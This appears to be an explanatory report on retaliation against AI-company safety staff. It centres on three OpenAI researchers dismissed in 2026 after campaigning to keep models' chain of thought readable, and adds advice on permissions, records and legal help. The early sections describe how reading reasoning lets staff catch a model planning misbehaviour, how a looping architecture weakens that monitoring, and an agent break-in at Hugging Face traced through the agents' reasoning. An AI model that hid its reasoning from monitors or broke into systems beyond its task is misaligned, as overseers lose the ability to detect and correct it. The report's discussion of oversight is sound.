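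The bias runs in both directions, because lists of notable whistleblowers also miss most minor retaliation, such as an engineer being quietly passed over for promotion. A better study would follow everyone who raised a concern at several companies and compare their pay, reviews and departures with those of similar colleagues who didn't. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and contains only people whose reports succeeded. Their figures still show what retaliation looks like when a dispute becomes serious.

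### The campaign for readable reasoning at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The three had spent months arguing that people must remain able to read AI models' reasoning.

Modern models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer hard questions. Staff can read these steps and sometimes see that a model intends to do something it shouldn't. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that much of what is known about the Hugging Face break-in comes from the reasoning the agents left behind. The steps may not fully match what happens inside the model, but safety researchers have few good substitutes. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies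 to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

A newer design makes the written steps less informative. A conventional language model passes information through a stack of layers once for each piece of text it produces. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends some of that information back to earlier layers, so it can work for longer before writing anything. Understanding AI illustrates the appeal with a 100-layer model that uses its layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model and need less memory.

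OpenAI's own documentation for Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The critics were more worried about later models that might loop many more times. A company that gave up such designs alone could fall behind its rivals, so the three researchers wanted a commitment from the whole industry.

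### Their allies and their outside contacts

The fullest account of the dispute is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI message channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal.

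Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. According to the letter the three later published, directors and executives supported his work, and he kept his own managers informed. He had tested the idea with colleagues, shown it to the chief scientist and reached the board, which is more than most employees manage. But a director can like a proposal without committing to defend its author, and neither the board member nor the executive has publicly described what they did when OpenAI began to suspect him.

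As part of his job at OpenAI, Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs. Some people at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR might not get enough access. He wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

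Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and the three researchers' letter credits her with coining the word "pacing".

### The phone inspections and the dismissals

On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the team suspected Greenblatt of being the source and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

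A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026) that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

The researchers say they received the reasons orally and never got a written explanation.

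| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but that wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets | The same |
| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access and hadn't removed it when she asked | The access itself was not a problem |

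OpenAI had connected Wang to the executive's inbox so that she could help with recruiting. She says she couldn't remove it herself and asked the IT department to do so. Nearly a year later, she says, she opened a sensitive message by mistake because her phone mixed the two inboxes. She told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the newspaper that the access was not a problem. If so, the company must have objected to something else about it, or had another reason that Wang says she never heard.

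### The letter and OpenAI's answer

The three fired researchers published a letter on October 8 to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to let in outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that staff had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. thezvi quotes another request, that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

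OpenAI had already given its main explanation at the start of October, when a spokesperson told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9, the company's research leaders added that investigators had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the statement, which Financial Express printed in full, they said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes.

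OpenAI also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also claimed that all three broke its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Wang replied that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. If so, an employee can't answer the accusation, because nobody states it.

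At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups.

### What outsiders don't know

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled or identified the breach that went beyond the letter. Outsiders don't know what the deleted messages contained, who gave The Information its story, who decided on the dismissals, or whether Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt was in writing and covered Signal.

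The facts that look most suspicious are consistent with both retaliation and an honest leak investigation. OpenAI dismissed three of its most outspoken safety researchers on the same day, which is what retaliation would look like. But the three also had unusually close contact with outside safety researchers, so an honest investigation would have led to them too. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because neither side can use them to prove its case. A security team may reasonably wonder what a suspect deleted, while Korbak can reasonably call the setting a basic security practice.

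Some explanations fall in between. Balesni told followers that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. In that case the company's stated reason would be true, but they would still have lost their jobs because of their safety advocacy.

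The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Investigators questioned more people than the three OpenAI dismissed. The case for retaliation would be strong if some of the others had never criticised the company's safety work and kept their jobs with a warning after also using Signal with outsiders. It would be weak if OpenAI had dismissed people who had no record of advocacy but had behaved similarly. The company could let an independent lawyer compare the cases without publishing anyone's name.

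### How the dismissals affected other people

Employees can become more careful without knowing whether a colleague was really dismissed for raising concerns. Understanding AI points out that a company which had dismissed people for this would have a strong incentive to deny it, so OpenAI's denial can't do much to reassure its staff. Korbak said that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, though those colleagues probably had few other people they could tell. Thezvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly, but staff stay quiet about personnel matters for many reasons.

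The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, on November 16, the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside groups, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI will give the groups some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records.

The access is much narrower than the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September. None of the groups can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the groups, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the groups can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over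 time. All three former employees criticised the terms. The requirement to involve OpenAI is unlikely to encourage employees who already fear talking to outsiders.

The researchers got public agreement with everything they asked for, but only part of the outside scrutiny they wanted. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI will avoid harder-to-read designs, and three of the people most likely to notice such designs no longer work there.

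### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru helped lead a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models. Her manager approved it, according to AIWI, but executives blocked its publication. Gebru objected and left that December. She has always said that Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

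Employees often look first for a manager's approval, but in Gebru's case that approval lasted only until someone more senior disagreed. The case also shows that trying to limit criticism can spread it. About 7,000 people signed an open letter, members of Congress sent Google questions, and far more people heard of the paper than would have otherwise. AIWI says the case contributed to changes in how Google organised its work on responsible AI. But Google made those changes without Gebru, and reorganising the ethics team didn't necessarily make it stronger.

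### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which is most of what many people at a fast-growing company own.

Employees faced the threat just when they would otherwise have become free to speak. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed. AIWI cites an estimate that the agreements bound more than 500 people. Only five have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them, though others may have had no reason to announce it.

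Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which would have restricted his criticism of it, when he left in April 2024. His refusal put about $2 million at risk, or 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported the following month that he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. His refusal helped to expose the agreements.

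Politicians then pressed the company. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) covers a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley that August. Around the same time, according to CapEdge, Altman announced that OpenAI had removed both the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. An employee who refused to sign therefore changed a rule that affected hundreds of colleagues, but few people can afford to risk most of their savings to do the same.

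### Getting permission for outside contacts

Balesni and Korbak both believed they had permission to talk to outsiders. An employee in their position should ask for it in writing, naming the person, the subject, the channel and an end date. The engineer in the example might write to the head of safety: "I'd like to ask Sam at METR how they monitor test agents, in our shared channel, until the end of March. I won't share logs or anything about model design. Is that all right?"

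Companies protect some subjects much more closely than others. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, it encouraged staff to share information but excluded categories such as model architectures. The leak investigation at OpenAI also centred on model architecture. Safety concerns about a model's design are therefore especially risky to discuss outside the company.

Staying on the approved channel is also safer, because disappearing messages protect a conversation from theft but delete the employee's best proof that it was harmless.

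A company can withdraw written permission or claim that a particular message went beyond it. A manager may also approve something that the security team later treats as a violation. A written record at least proves that the employee was given permission, though the company may still dispute what it covered.

### Using only the data the job requires

The engineer maintains the test software and can open its logs without asking anyone. A badly configured tool might also expose the research lead's private messages, and those might show who knew about the missing monitors. But reading them would give the company a reason to fire the engineer that has nothing to do with the tests.

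Wang's experience suggests that employees who still have access to an old inbox or folder should ask in writing for that access to be removed before a dispute begins. They should ask again if nothing happens, and copy in the person whose data it is. Even this might not have protected Wang, who says she asked, made a mistake and reported it immediately.

Careful employees can fall under suspicion just because they had legitimate access. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, e-mails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. Such a tool can list the people who could have leaked something, and that list will usually include the safety researchers who know most about a danger.

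### Keeping dated records

If the engineer gets a poor review in March, what earlier reviews said and when the engineer first raised the concern will matter. Short notes made on the day are more convincing than later recollections: "12 January, told the research lead that the monitors don't cover test agents. Lead said the sandbox is enough." After a meeting, the engineer can e-mail the same summary to the research lead, who can then correct any mistakes.

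Deciding where to keep these notes is harder. If they are only on the company's systems, the engineer will lose them on the day they are dismissed. Sending company documents to a private account may break a confidentiality rule and get the engineer dismissed. A private diary of dates and conversations, with no technical details, is probably safer, though a lawyer should advise on what the engineer's contract and the law allow.

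The records an employee keeps can show that a punishment followed a concern, but not that the concern caused it. A manager may have decided on a bad review before the employee said anything. The records can also help the company, because its lawyers may get to read them, including any angry notes.

### Seeing a lawyer early

AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before raising anything, even internally. That is too much for an ordinary question about a log file, and an engineer who followed it strictly would ask fewer questions. Legal advice makes sense when raising a concern could delay or block a release or involves accusing a senior person, and certainly before any contact with outsiders.

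An independent lawyer can explain which whistleblower laws apply, read the employment contract and find out what happens to the employee's shares. Kokotajlo's colleagues would have wanted to know about the exit agreement before they resigned, while they could still plan. The lawyer can also advise on what to do if the security team asks for a personal phone. An employee can ask for time to call the lawyer first, but refusing outright may damage the company's trust in them.

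A lawyer can't stop a company from dismissing an employee, and winning in court may not reverse the dismissal. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla after helping to prevent an incident, and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He brought two legal cases and won both. According to AIWI, he received about £10,000 and is still out of work.
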